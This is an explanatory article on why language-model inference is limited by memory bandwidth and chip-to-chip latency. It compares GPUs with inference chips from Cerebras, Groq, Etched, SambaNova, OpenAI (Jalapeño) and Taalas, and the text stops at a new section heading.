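# Model-specific chips and very fast AI inference: could they change the pace of AI deployment and development?

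## What limits how fast a language model can write?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. It makes each prediction using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Running a trained model is called inference. Most inference happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that can run any supported model that fits in their memory. Several companies now sell chips designed mainly for inference, with speed as the main selling point, and at least one, the start-up Taalas, builds a single model into the silicon itself.

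Speed here means tokens per second. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, put the standard service of Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 at about 40 tokens per second. A 10,000-token answer takes about 250 seconds at that speed, and would take 0.6 seconds at 17,000 tokens per second, roughly what Taalas claims for a small model. Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *SiFAR*, put human reading speed at 4 to 7 tokens per second, so even the slower service writes faster than people read. But reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using other programs) feed much of their output into further steps. People don't read most of those tokens, but any delay in producing them delays the result.

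### One token at a time

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from the earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which usually holds most of the weights, transforms the result. Both steps consist mainly of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the whole stack again. The model can't produce token 500 until token 499 has been chosen, because token 499 is part of the input.

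Inference has two phases, which strain a chip differently. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt. The prompt's tokens all exist already, so the chip can work on them in parallel and use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens at once. In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time. It uses each fetched weight for a single multiplication and must fetch it again for the next token, because the fast memory on the processor is far too small to hold the whole model. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory. They both work at Google, and they note that no GPU, and none of Google's own accelerators up to that point, was designed solely for language-model inference.

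Attention adds a second load on memory. It needs a pair of intermediate results, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Recomputing them at each step would waste work, so the chip stores them in what engineers call the KV cache, which grows with the conversation. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one request, with numbers stored in 16 bits:

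KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

For each token, the cache stores a key and a value for every key-value head in every layer, at two bytes per number. Heads are the parallel attention units inside a layer. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, so its cache grows by about a third of a megabyte per token. It reaches 1.3 GB after 4,000 tokens and 43 GB after 128,000. GPT-3, an older model that gave every attention head its own keys and values, would need 618 GB for 128,000 tokens, compared with 350 GB for its weights. The chip has to read the cache at every step, so the model writes more slowly as a conversation gets longer.

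### The memory ceiling

A GPU keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and outside its die. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can pass from one to the other. If each new token requires the chip to read the weights once, a simple upper limit follows for per-user speed, the tokens per second that one request receives:

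maximum per-user speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

An example in *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) shows that reading weights from memory can limit speed far more than arithmetic does. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each occupies 14 GB. Each token requires one pass over the weights, which takes about 7 milliseconds on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020 that reads 2,039 GB per second. This limits it to about 145 tokens per second. Each weight also requires a multiplication and an addition, or 14 billion operations per token. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second, enough for about 22,000 tokens per second, or about 150 times the memory limit.

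Newer chips have not closed this gap. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Patel and Singh applied the ceiling formula to a range of current hardware, and a few of their results, in tokens per second for a single request, look like this:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | 70 billion weights, 16-bit | 70 billion weights, 4-bit | 8 billion weights, 4-bit |
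|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 34 | 137 | 1,200 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 7.37 TB/s | 53 | 211 | 1,843 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8.0 TB/s | 57 | 229 | 2,000 |
| Flagship phone | 0.077 TB/s | does not fit | does not fit | 19 |

These idealised bounds count only the weights, and including the KV cache lowers them. For the larger model, reading 43 GB of cache as well as 140 GB of weights reduces the B200's bound from 57 tokens per second to about 44.

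Under this formula, a model can write faster if the bandwidth increases or the bytes decrease. Quantization reduces the bytes by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises every ceiling fourfold, about as much as the bandwidth of Nvidia's hardware grew over the two generations from the A100 to the B200. Quantization can reduce accuracy. Patel and Singh report that some methods get down to three or four bits per weight with minimal loss, but quantizing the intermediate results too is considerably harder.

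Mixture-of-experts models reduce the bytes read per token in another way. They divide each layer's feed-forward weights into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5, one of the two models that Taneja and colleagues tested, stores 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them per token. At one byte per weight, the chip reads 17 GB per token instead of the 397 GB it would read for a conventional model of the same size, which raises the ceiling on writing speed by a factor of 23. The full model must still fit in memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

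### Per-user speed, throughput and parallel copies

A chip that spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory has room for other work, and operators fill it by batching. The chip fetches a weight once and uses it for the newest token of every request in the batch. This raises throughput, the tokens per second that the chip produces for all its requests together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out how far this can go in the simplest case, with one chip, short conversations and no mixture of experts. The best batch is the one at which arithmetic takes exactly as long as reading the weights:

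best batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For the A100 and 16-bit weights this comes to about 153 requests. In theory, each request in a batch of up to that size would still receive 145 tokens per second, and a full batch would raise the chip's total throughput from 145 to about 22,000 tokens per second.

Real systems do worse than Erdil's simplest case, which leaves out several things that grow with the batch. Each request has its own KV cache, and the chip has to read all of them. When many GPUs serve one model together, the traffic between them also grows. Batching also reduces the advantage of a mixture-of-experts model, because different requests use different experts. If each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts, chosen evenly and at random, Erdil's formula for the share of expert weights that a batch of b requests has to read is 1 − (1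 − 1/s)^b. With s = 32, a single request reads about 3% of the expert weights, 32 requests read 64%, and 100 requests read 96%, though real routing is less even than this. On a server with eight H200 GPUs, Taneja and colleagues found that the time per token rose more than 3.5-fold as the batch grew from 1 to 256. The server therefore produced up to 73 times as many tokens per second, but each user received them at less than a third of the speed.

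*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026), also for SemiAnalysis, compares the choice to one between a bus and a race car. A provider can run the same hardware anywhere between the two, and the faster settings cost more per token.

Buying more chips to run more copies of a model increases total throughput but not serial speed, the rate at which one line of thought advances. Serial speed is the same as per-user speed. A hundred copies, each writing 40 tokens per second, produce 4,000 tokens per second in total, and they finish a hundred separate questions a hundred times sooner than one copy would. But a single chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long, in which each step builds on the last, still takes 250 seconds however many copies are running.

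A chip's clock rate is also a poor guide to serial speed. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when the H100 was Nvidia's newest GPU, points out that a GPU ticks about a billion times per second but needs roughly 100 microseconds for a matrix multiplication that keeps its arithmetic units busy. A typical model does about 200 of these in sequence per token, which takes 20 milliseconds and limits it to 50 tokens per second. In tests by Taneja and colleagues, a small model took under 3 milliseconds per token on one GPU, so that limit has not held. The estimate assumed that the operator wants to keep the arithmetic units busy, which serving one request at a time doesn't do. The post is still right that many requests can share the 20 milliseconds without any one of them running faster.

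### Why GPUs fall short of the ceiling

Large models need several GPUs at once, whose bandwidth adds up. Shan and colleagues take a standard server with eight B200s, each reading 8 TB per second, for 64 TB per second in total. Their model is GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. At four bits per weight and with a single request, the server has to read about 21 GB per token, and

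64,000 GB/s ÷ 21 GB ≈ 3,050 tokens per second

or one token every 0.33 milliseconds. The figure excludes speculative decoding, a technique in which a quick draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Even so, real GPUs come nowhere near it.

Part of the shortfall comes from the way GPUs run programs. The software that serves a model breaks each pass into many small programs, called kernels, and launches them one after another. Each kernel has a start-up and a wind-down during which the chip reads no weights. According to the post on clock speeds, an A100 needs at least about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, however small. Two hundred of those in a row take 0.9 milliseconds, nearly three times the total time per GLM-5 token at the ceiling, even before accounting for memory bandwidth. Newer chips and software may launch kernels somewhat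 faster, but the problem is the order of magnitude of the delay. At ordinary serving speeds, with large batches, each kernel has so much work to do that the launch adds little to the total time.

*We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, reports that two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, used only about half of a single H100 GPU's memory bandwidth when running a small model for one request. Cohere (2026), which develops language models, calculated that another model could write at most about 470 tokens per second on an H100, but got 185 with vLLM, or 39% of that limit.

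Memory latency is the wait before the first byte of data arrives, while bandwidth is the number of bytes that arrive per second after that. Shan and colleagues report that bandwidth grows two to three times with each GPU generation, but latency does not improve. A conventional kernel writes its intermediate results to HBM and the next kernel reads them back, so a pass through the model incurs this wait repeatedly. The shorter the time per token, the larger the share spent waiting.

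Splitting a model across GPUs also adds delay because the GPUs must synchronize. When eight GPUs share a model, each reads an eighth of the weights and computes a partial result, and the partial results must be added up across all eight before the next step can start. This exchange happens twice in every layer. Taneja and colleagues timed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on H200 GPUs handling one request at a time. One GPU took 2.73 milliseconds per token. Eight GPUs have eight times the memory bandwidth, so they should ideally have taken 0.34 milliseconds, but they took 1.43. The exchanges accounted for 30% of that time. For small messages, most of an exchange was spent checking that every GPU was ready, which took 3.15 of the 5.11 microseconds in one exchange across eight GPUs. Removing the exchanges, which ruins the output but shows how much they slow the model, made it run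 43% faster. That is still only about a third of the ideal speed, so the other delays matter at least as much.

Adding more GPUs eventually makes things worse. Erdil models the time per token for N GPUs, with a batch small enough that arithmetic is not the constraint, as

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (N × memory bandwidth)

Adding GPUs shortens the time spent reading weights but lengthens the time spent exchanging results. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, with four exchanges per layer, speed peaks at about 26 GPUs. Each token then takes 1.6 milliseconds of reading and 2.6 milliseconds of exchanging, which gives 234 tokens per second. With 52 GPUs the reading takes half as long, but the total rises to 4.8 milliseconds and the speed falls to about 210 tokens per second. Erdil concludes that for inference at scale, the delay between chips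 limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. Patel and Singh consider the memory system the main limit, which is right for a single chip, the case they mostly examine.

This limit depends on how quickly chips can exchange small messages, and estimates of that speed differ widely. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study by Nvidia's research group, modelled the same 70-billion-weight Llama on 128 chips with current HBM and got about 2,100 tokens per second, nine times Erdil's maximum. Most of the difference comes from the assumed delay. They allow 1.5 microseconds per exchange across more than 16 chips and 0.2 microseconds across fewer, values that other specialised hardware has demonstrated. The delay measured on eight H200s was 5.11 microseconds, about 25 times their value for a group that size. Their result is best read as an estimate of what engineers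 could reach with much better connections between chips, while Erdil's is closer to what a buyer could get from the GPUs of the time.

### Three ways to go faster

The first is better software on the same GPUs. In *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) fused the entire pass through a small model into a single kernel, so the chip loses no time between kernels. Others have built on the idea, including Cohere, with a full serving system, and the developers of TileRT, an engine that keeps one kernel running for the whole answer. Taneja and colleagues sped up the exchanges between GPUs with three changes. The switch that connects the GPUs adds up their partial results, so each GPU receives only the finished sum. Each GPU alternates between two areas of memory when writing its partial results, so it can move on before its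 partners have finished reading. It also starts fetching its partners' results before it knows they are ready, and checks afterwards. On eight GPUs, the three changes together cut the exchange from 5.11 to 2.44 microseconds and raised the speed of the small Llama by 18.6%. Such software can bring a GPU closer to its memory ceiling but can't raise that ceiling.

A designer can raise memory bandwidth by storing the weights in SRAM on the processor die itself. SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up far more silicon per byte. Cerebras, which makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer, fits 44 GB of SRAM on it and quotes a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times that of a B200. For an 8-billion-weight model at one byte per weight, the formula would then allow 2.6 million tokens per second. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras offers speeds in the thousands, so memory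 bandwidth is no longer the main limit at this point. Similarly, in a model by Davies and colleagues, doubling or quadrupling HBM bandwidth brings large gains, but beyond that, delays between chips cancel most of the improvement. SRAM's capacity is also a problem. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM insufficient by itself because language models soon outgrew what fits on the die, and they point out that both Cerebras and Groq, another maker of such chips, later had to add external memory.

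The third way is to build the weights into the circuit, so the chip doesn't have to load them. The bytes read per token in the ceiling formula then shrink to the KV cache, which still needs ordinary writable memory because it changes with every token. The design is possible because a finished model's weights don't change during inference, but a chip made for one model cannot run another. Davies and colleagues judged in 2025 that reaching 10,000 tokens per second per user would require smaller models, shorter conversations or new algorithms, whatever the memory technology. Taalas's 17,000 is consistent with that judgment because the model on its chip is small.

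## How do programmable inference chips run faster than GPUs?

Programmable inference chips load a model's weights into writable memory, as GPUs do, so an operator can switch to a better model when one comes out. They gain speed over GPUs in two ways. Cerebras and Groq keep the weights in SRAM on the processor die, which raises the limit that memory bandwidth sets on speed by orders of magnitude. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, keeps the weights in HBM and is designed to remove the delays that keep GPUs far below their own limit. SRAM gives the higher speeds, but it holds so little that a very large model needs twenty or more of Cerebras' wafers, or more than a thousand of Groq's smaller chips.

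### A whole wafer as one chip

Factories print many copies of a chip on a round wafer of silicon and then cut them apart. The printing machine can expose at most 858 mm² at a time, which limits the size of an ordinary chip. Cerebras instead prints 84 identical blocks side by side and leaves them joined. Its current processor, the WSE-3, is a square 21.5 cm on a side, about 54 times the area of the largest ordinary chip. Wires link each block to its neighbours across the narrow strips where a saw would normally cut.

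A chip of this size always has defects. Xie and colleagues note that when a conventional processor is close to the size limit, typically well under half of the dies work. Cerebras divides its wafer into 970,000 very small cores and enables 900,000 of them. It also orders a separate set of masks, the stencils that print the upper layers of wiring, for each batch of wafers so that the wiring bypasses the defective cores. The extra masks are expensive, but nearly every wafer ends up usable.

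SRAM takes up half of the wafer and holds 44 GB, while a typical large processor has a few hundred megabytes of it. The chip can read all of the memory's many small banks at once, which brings the total bandwidth to 21 petabytes per second. The table compares the WSE-3 with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU and the Groq 3, a small SRAM chip discussed below. The time to read the whole memory once is also the minimum time per token for a conventional model that fills it.

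| Chip | Main memory | Memory bandwidth | Time to read all of it once | Links to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB HBM | 8 TB/s | 36 ms | 900 GB/s |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 TB/s | 0.003 ms | 1,200 GB/s |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms | 150 GB/s |

The wafer's arithmetic speed is less exceptional. When Cerebras introduced the WSE-3 in 2024, it advertised 125 petaflops, or 125 quadrillion operations per second. Xie and colleagues point out that the chip reaches this speed only if it can skip seven of every eight multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Otherwise it does 15.6 petaflops. A single Blackwell Ultra GPU does 13.5, although on 4-bit numbers, which need much less circuitry than the wafer's 16-bit ones.

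### Why decoding suits the wafer

Decode depends on bandwidth far more than on arithmetic, and Erdil's formula for the best batch size shows how much better the wafer fits it than a GPU does. On the A100, arithmetic and memory were in balance at about 153 requests. With the wafer's figures and 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes each, the formula gives

2 × 15.6 ÷ (2 × 21) ≈ 0.74

which is less than one request. The wafer's memory can keep all of its arithmetic busy for a single user, so Cerebras doesn't have to collect a large batch to use the chip well. Xie and colleagues make the same point with a decode step that needs two operations for each byte it reads. Nvidia's GPUs and Groq's chips could do at most dozens or hundreds of teraflops on it, because they would be waiting for memory. The wafer could in theory do its full 15.6 petaflops, or 15,600 teraflops.

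Keeping the work on one wafer also shortens the exchanges that slow down a group of GPUs, because the cores add up their partial results over the wafer's own wiring. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) puts the combined bandwidth of that wiring at 53.5 petabytes per second in its newest system, more than 200 times the bandwidth linking the 72 GPUs in an Nvidia Rubin rack. Xie and colleagues caution that such comparisons are not like for like, because they assume the data can stay on the wafer.

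A single wafer draws about 25 kW, which makes it difficult to cool. Cerebras pumps about 100 litres of coolant per minute past it, nearly three times the flow per kilowatt that Nvidia's Blackwell racks need. The coolant has to be at about 21°C, so Cerebras' site in Oklahoma runs a large chiller plant. Nvidia's racks accept water at up to 45°C, which a data centre can cool without chillers for much of the year. A building designed for GPUs therefore needs larger pumps and pipes, and often more chilling, to house these systems.

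### Splitting a model across wafers

The wafer exchanges data with the outside world at only 150 GB/s, a sixth of what a single Blackwell GPU can send to other GPUs. Cerebras can't raise this by adding network circuits only to the blocks at the edge, because the wiring between blocks works only if all the blocks are identical. It would have to add the circuits to all 84 blocks, and the interior ones would take space from cores and memory without being able to reach the outside.

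Refilling the wafer's 44 GB at 150 GB/s takes 0.29 seconds, long enough for a fast model to generate several hundred tokens, so the weights have to stay on the wafer. Cerebras gives each wafer a run of complete layers, because if it divided each layer among several wafers, as GPU operators do, partial results would have to cross the slow link in every layer. After the last layer on one wafer, only a small set of intermediate results moves to the next wafer. For Llama 3 70B, which Cerebras has spread over four wafers, this is 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The link can carry that in a tenth of a microsecond, although the network between the wafers adds a delay of about 5 microseconds.

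This method, called pipeline parallelism, makes room for larger models but doesn't make them generate text faster. Only one wafer works on a given token at a time, and each transfer between wafers adds delay. The other wafers sit idle unless they have other requests to process, so keeping them all busy requires at least as many requests in progress as there are wafers. Each request needs its own KV cache, which takes up space in the same 44 GB of memory as the weights.

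Running Llama 3 70B on four wafers leaves little memory for long requests. The wafers hold 176 GB and the weights take 140 GB at 16 bits, which leaves 36 GB for caches. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median length of about 96,000 tokens. A request that long needs about 32 GB of cache in this model, so the four wafers have room for only one, although they need four to stay busy. Each added wafer provides another 44 GB but also needs another request to stay busy, which uses 32 GB at this length. The weights and one such request per wafer therefore fit only on 12 or more wafers.

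Cerebras' engineers have ways to ease this. Each system comes with a server that can store the caches of inactive conversations in 6 TB of ordinary memory, though moving 32 GB back to the wafer takes about 0.2 seconds. Storing weights and caches in fewer bits also helps, and newer models compress their caches heavily. Cerebras plans for an average request of 64,000 tokens. Xie and colleagues suspect that this average is low because Cerebras' public service capped requests at 128,000 tokens. Almost half of the requests they collected were longer than that.

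### The wafer arithmetic for a very large model

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight:

1.6 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 800 GB

800 GB ÷ 44 GB per wafer ≈ 18.2

The model therefore needs at least 19 wafers for its weights alone, before any KV cache. SemiAnalysis's estimates start just above this number. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues used 24 systems, each with one wafer, in their DeepSeek V4 example. In August, *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) put the minimum at around 20 systems for a context of a million tokens, and around 40 for 256 simultaneous requests. Forty wafers hold 1,760 GB. If the weights take 800 GB of that, each of the 256 requests has less than 4 GB for its cache, which is feasible only because DeepSeek's design compresses the cache so much. Forty systems would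 also draw about a megawatt.

GPUs provide far more fast memory for the same price. According to the May estimate, 24 Cerebras systems cost as much as five racks of Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and each rack has 20 TB of HBM. One rack has about 19 times as much fast memory as all 24 wafers together, so it can serve many more users, each at a lower speed.

SRAM's small capacity is a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest open models, because the chips have to store every expert even though each token uses only some of them. The 17 GB of weights that Qwen3.5 reads per token would fit on a single wafer, but all its weights would take up ten.

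Passing data through 19 wafers and back to the first also takes 95 microseconds per token, at 5 microseconds per crossing. Reading all 800 GB from SRAM would take only 38 microseconds, and a mixture-of-experts model reads much less data. In August, Xie and colleagues expected Cerebras' existing system to reach about 2,000 tokens per second on the largest models, or 500 microseconds per token. At that speed, the crossings would take about a fifth of the time.

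Despite these limits, Cerebras runs large models on its wafers. In their May article, Xie and colleagues noted that the largest model in full production on Cerebras' public cloud had 120 billion weights. The same month, VentureBeat reported that Cerebras was running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens per second, as measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

Better manufacturing will not bring much more memory. Cerebras' first wafer, made with a 16-nanometre process, had 18 GB of SRAM. The second, at 7 nanometres, had 40 GB, and the third, at 5 nanometres, has only 44 GB, even though it has about 50% more logic transistors than the second. SRAM cells in the most common 3-nanometre process are no smaller than at 5 nanometres, and Xie and colleagues expect no improvement at 2 nanometres either. Cerebras can fit more SRAM on a wafer only by giving up cores.

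Cerebras therefore kept the same wafer and doubled its clock speed for its CS-4 system, announced in August 2026. Memory bandwidth rises to 43 petabytes per second, the external link doubles to 300 GB/s, and a crossing through the network takes 3 microseconds instead of 5. Power per wafer nearly doubles, while memory capacity stays at 44 GB. For a later system, the CS-6, Cerebras plans to stack DRAM, the denser memory that HBM also uses, on top of the wafer. In May, Xie and colleagues questioned the timing and feasibility of such plans, because bonding a second wafer to a chip this large creates difficult thermal and mechanical problems.

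### Groq's small chips and Nvidia's GPUs

Groq put SRAM on chips of ordinary size and connected hundreds of them. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired some of its staff, and it now sells a rack called the Groq 3 LPX. According to Nvidia, the rack has 256 chips with 500 MB of SRAM each, for a total of 128 GB and a combined bandwidth of 40 petabytes per second. Each chip can do about 1.2 petaflops on 8-bit numbers, so Erdil's formula gives a best batch size of four requests, close to the wafer's figure and far below the A100's.

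Groq avoids delays mainly by scheduling everything in advance. On a GPU, the hardware decides while the program is running when each piece of work starts. Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, sets the time of every calculation and transfer beforehand. The chips' clocks drift apart slightly, and the hardware corrects for this so that hundreds of chips can run in step. Scheduling in advance removes the readiness checks that took up most of the time in each small exchange in the GPU tests by Taneja and colleagues.

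Each Groq chip can also send about 1,200 GB/s to other chips, eight times as much as a whole Cerebras wafer. But each chip has only 500 MB of memory, so the weights of the 1.6-trillion-weight model, stored at 4 bits each, would fill 1,600 chips, or more than six racks, again without any KV cache.

Nvidia solves this by leaving the parts that need a lot of memory on GPUs. An LPX rack works beside a Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's rack of Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt and keep the KV cache in their HBM. For each new token, they run the attention steps, which read the cache. The Groq chips run the feed-forward steps, including the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and send the results back. Engineers call this attention–feed-forward disaggregation. Keeping the cache on the GPUs frees the Groq chips' fast SRAM for the feed-forward weights, which make up most of the model.

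In this arrangement, data crosses between the two racks twice per layer, because attention and feed-forward steps alternate in every layer. If a model with 60 layers generates 1,000 tokens per second, each crossing and its associated computation can take only about 8 microseconds. Nvidia also suggests using the racks for speculative decoding, in which the Groq chips run the small draft model and the GPUs check its proposed tokens. The racks then exchange data once per group of drafted tokens instead of twice per layer.

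Nvidia claims that the pair can produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its Blackwell-generation GB200 racks when running a model with 2 trillion weights at 400 tokens per second per user. Much of that ratio comes from the choice of speed. GPU throughput falls very steeply near the top of a GPU's speed range, so almost any system that still works well at those speeds will beat GPUs by a large multiple. Nvidia was shipping its first production LPX racks in December 2026, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*.

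Cerebras has also begun to pair its wafers with GPUs. AMD (2026) announced in July that its Helios GPU racks would share inference work with the wafers, and in December Nvidia announced a system that uses Blackwell Ultra racks for prefill and Cerebras' CS-3 systems for decode. The GPUs send the finished KV cache to the wafers once. The wafers then don't have to do prefill, which depends on arithmetic capacity, and they have relatively little of that, but the cache still takes up their SRAM. Cerebras says that the CS-4 will also support the finer split that Nvidia uses with Groq's chips, which would leave the cache on the GPUs.

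A drawback of splitting the work this way is that the operator has to choose how many chips of each kind to buy and then keep that ratio for years. In August, Xie and colleagues pointed out that the right ratio has already changed more than once. Reasoning models increased the amount of decode, and then agents, which repeatedly send much of the same prompt, reduced the computation needed for prefill. An operator with only GPUs can move them from one task to the other. In a mixed system, the GPUs can still take on other work when there is less prefill to do, but the SRAM chips are much less flexible.

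### SambaNova and Etched

SambaNova, a Californian company, aims to reduce the time that GPUs lose between kernels. Its compiler lays out a series of operations across the chip's units, so that results stream directly from one operation to the next instead of going back to main memory each time. The chips also combine three kinds of memory: a small amount of SRAM, some HBM, and a larger pool of slower DRAM. Together, these let a few chips hold a large model.

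Etched, founded in 2022, bet that transformers would remain the dominant kind of model and built hardware for them alone before widening its aim to inference in general. Hamid (2026), in *Etched*, highlights that Etched runs transistors at much lower voltages than usual. The power that a chip uses for switching grows with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that part of the power by about three quarters. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, so this reduces the energy used per computation but doesn't directly give one user a faster answer. Hamid, who works for Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that backs Etched, gives no speed measurements but reports that the trading firm Jane Street received the first rack in July 2026 and was already using it in production. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, mention the possible weakness that Etched's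 arithmetic units work on very large blocks of numbers and may need large batches or models of exactly the right dimensions to fill them.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI designed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom only for language-model inference, but not for any particular model. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it aimed to combine the throughput of leading AI chips with delays closer to those of the fastest specialised systems. The chip uses HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, with a bandwidth of 15.4 TB/s, nearly twice that of a B200. It is rated at 700 watts, compared with 1,200 for the GPU in a GB200 system.

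Most of Jalapeño's design is meant to get closer to the memory ceiling when batches are small. On a GPU, every request for data passes through a complicated memory system, which adds delay. Jalapeño's cores and HBM are divided into slices, and each group of cores has a short, direct path to its own slice. Software places the weights and KV cache so that most reads stay local. A separate network carries data between slices, and each core fetches data before it needs it. OpenAI's software also keeps one program looping on the chip, much like the fused kernels that Spector and colleagues wrote for GPUs. Unlike Nvidia with its Groq racks, OpenAI runs prefill and decode on the same chips, so a shift in the balance between the two can't leave some chips idle.

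OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, and believes that this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, which is also very fast. Their count ends in November 2025 and is longer mainly because it starts when OpenAI began hiring the team, in mid-2024. OpenAI says that its own models shortened the work and that AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix units by 10%, but it hasn't shown how long the project would have taken without them. Shan and colleagues agree that AI helped, but also credit a large budget, a strong team and practical design choices.

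AI probably made a clearer difference to the software. New chips often fail because nobody has written good programs for them, and each new model needs its own programs. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that the team used Codex, its coding agent, to reach high performance within two months on three open models outside Jalapeño's original production plan. For some parts of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some speeds in less than two weeks.

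The same OpenAI report contains the first performance results. OpenAI used InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, to compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell systems, both without speculative decoding. The prompts were about 8,000 tokens long and the answers about 1,000. Throughput here includes both prompt and answer tokens and is divided by the chips' rated power.

| Model | Nvidia system | Top per-user speed, Jalapeño | Top per-user speed, Nvidia | Jalapeño's advantage in peak throughput per kW | Its advantage at Nvidia's top speed |
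|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1,459 | 535 | 1.9× | 54× |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 700 | 169 | 1.7× | 104× |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 694 | 182 | 1.5× | 56× |

The very large ratios in the last column occur where the GPU runs at its highest speed per user. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 system produced 11,781 tokens per second per kilowatt when it served many users slowly, but only 118 when it gave one user the highest possible speed. Jalapeño still produced 12,258 at that speed, or 62% of its own peak. Switching to Jalapeño would give 1.7 times the throughput per kilowatt to an operator who serves everyone slowly, and far more to one who sells speeds of 150 tokens per second or higher. The larger gain is more important because it would greatly reduce the power needed for fast service.

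The chip still runs well below its ceiling for a single user. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights per token, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits. Shan and colleagues mention configurations of 8 and 32 chips. Even with 8 chips, the formula from the previous section gives a ceiling of about 6,700 tokens per second, almost ten times the measured 700.

Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño industry-leading, with several qualifications. OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models scored about as well as they do on Nvidia chips on a set of school mathematics problems, but they did not run the full set of tests. They also saw no results on AgentX, their benchmark of long conversations with many turns, which is much closer to how agents use a model. An advantage on single short prompts may shrink in such conversations,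 because the system also has to store, find and reload many KV caches.

They also think Jalapeño should be compared with Nvidia's Rubin rather than Blackwell. Jalapeño uses the same generation of memory as Rubin, which was already reaching customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expected most of the production late in 2027. Compared with the Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar. The Rubin results used speculative decoding and Jalapeño's did not, so OpenAI has room to improve. But the Rubin results came from early hardware, and Nvidia's software for it will improve too.

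Jalapeño comes surprisingly close to the speed of Cerebras' wafers on large models, even though it uses ordinary HBM and the wafers have more than a thousand times its memory bandwidth. It generated 694 tokens per second with Kimi K2.5, about 30% fewer than the 981 Cerebras reached with the closely related K2.6. The real gap is probably wider, because OpenAI's figure comes from a laboratory test with one request at a time and Cerebras' comes from a customer service.

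## How is a model built into the chip itself?

The chips in the previous section all load a model's weights into memory. A hard-wired chip is made with one model's weights built into its circuits. Taalas, a start-up founded in Toronto in 2023, presented one called the HC1 in February 2026. It runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, and Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. The fastest programmable system in the company's comparison reached just under 2,000. The HC1 stores its weights in so few bits that the model's answers get worse, and it has little room for long conversations. A model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 200 such chips.

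### Weights in the wiring

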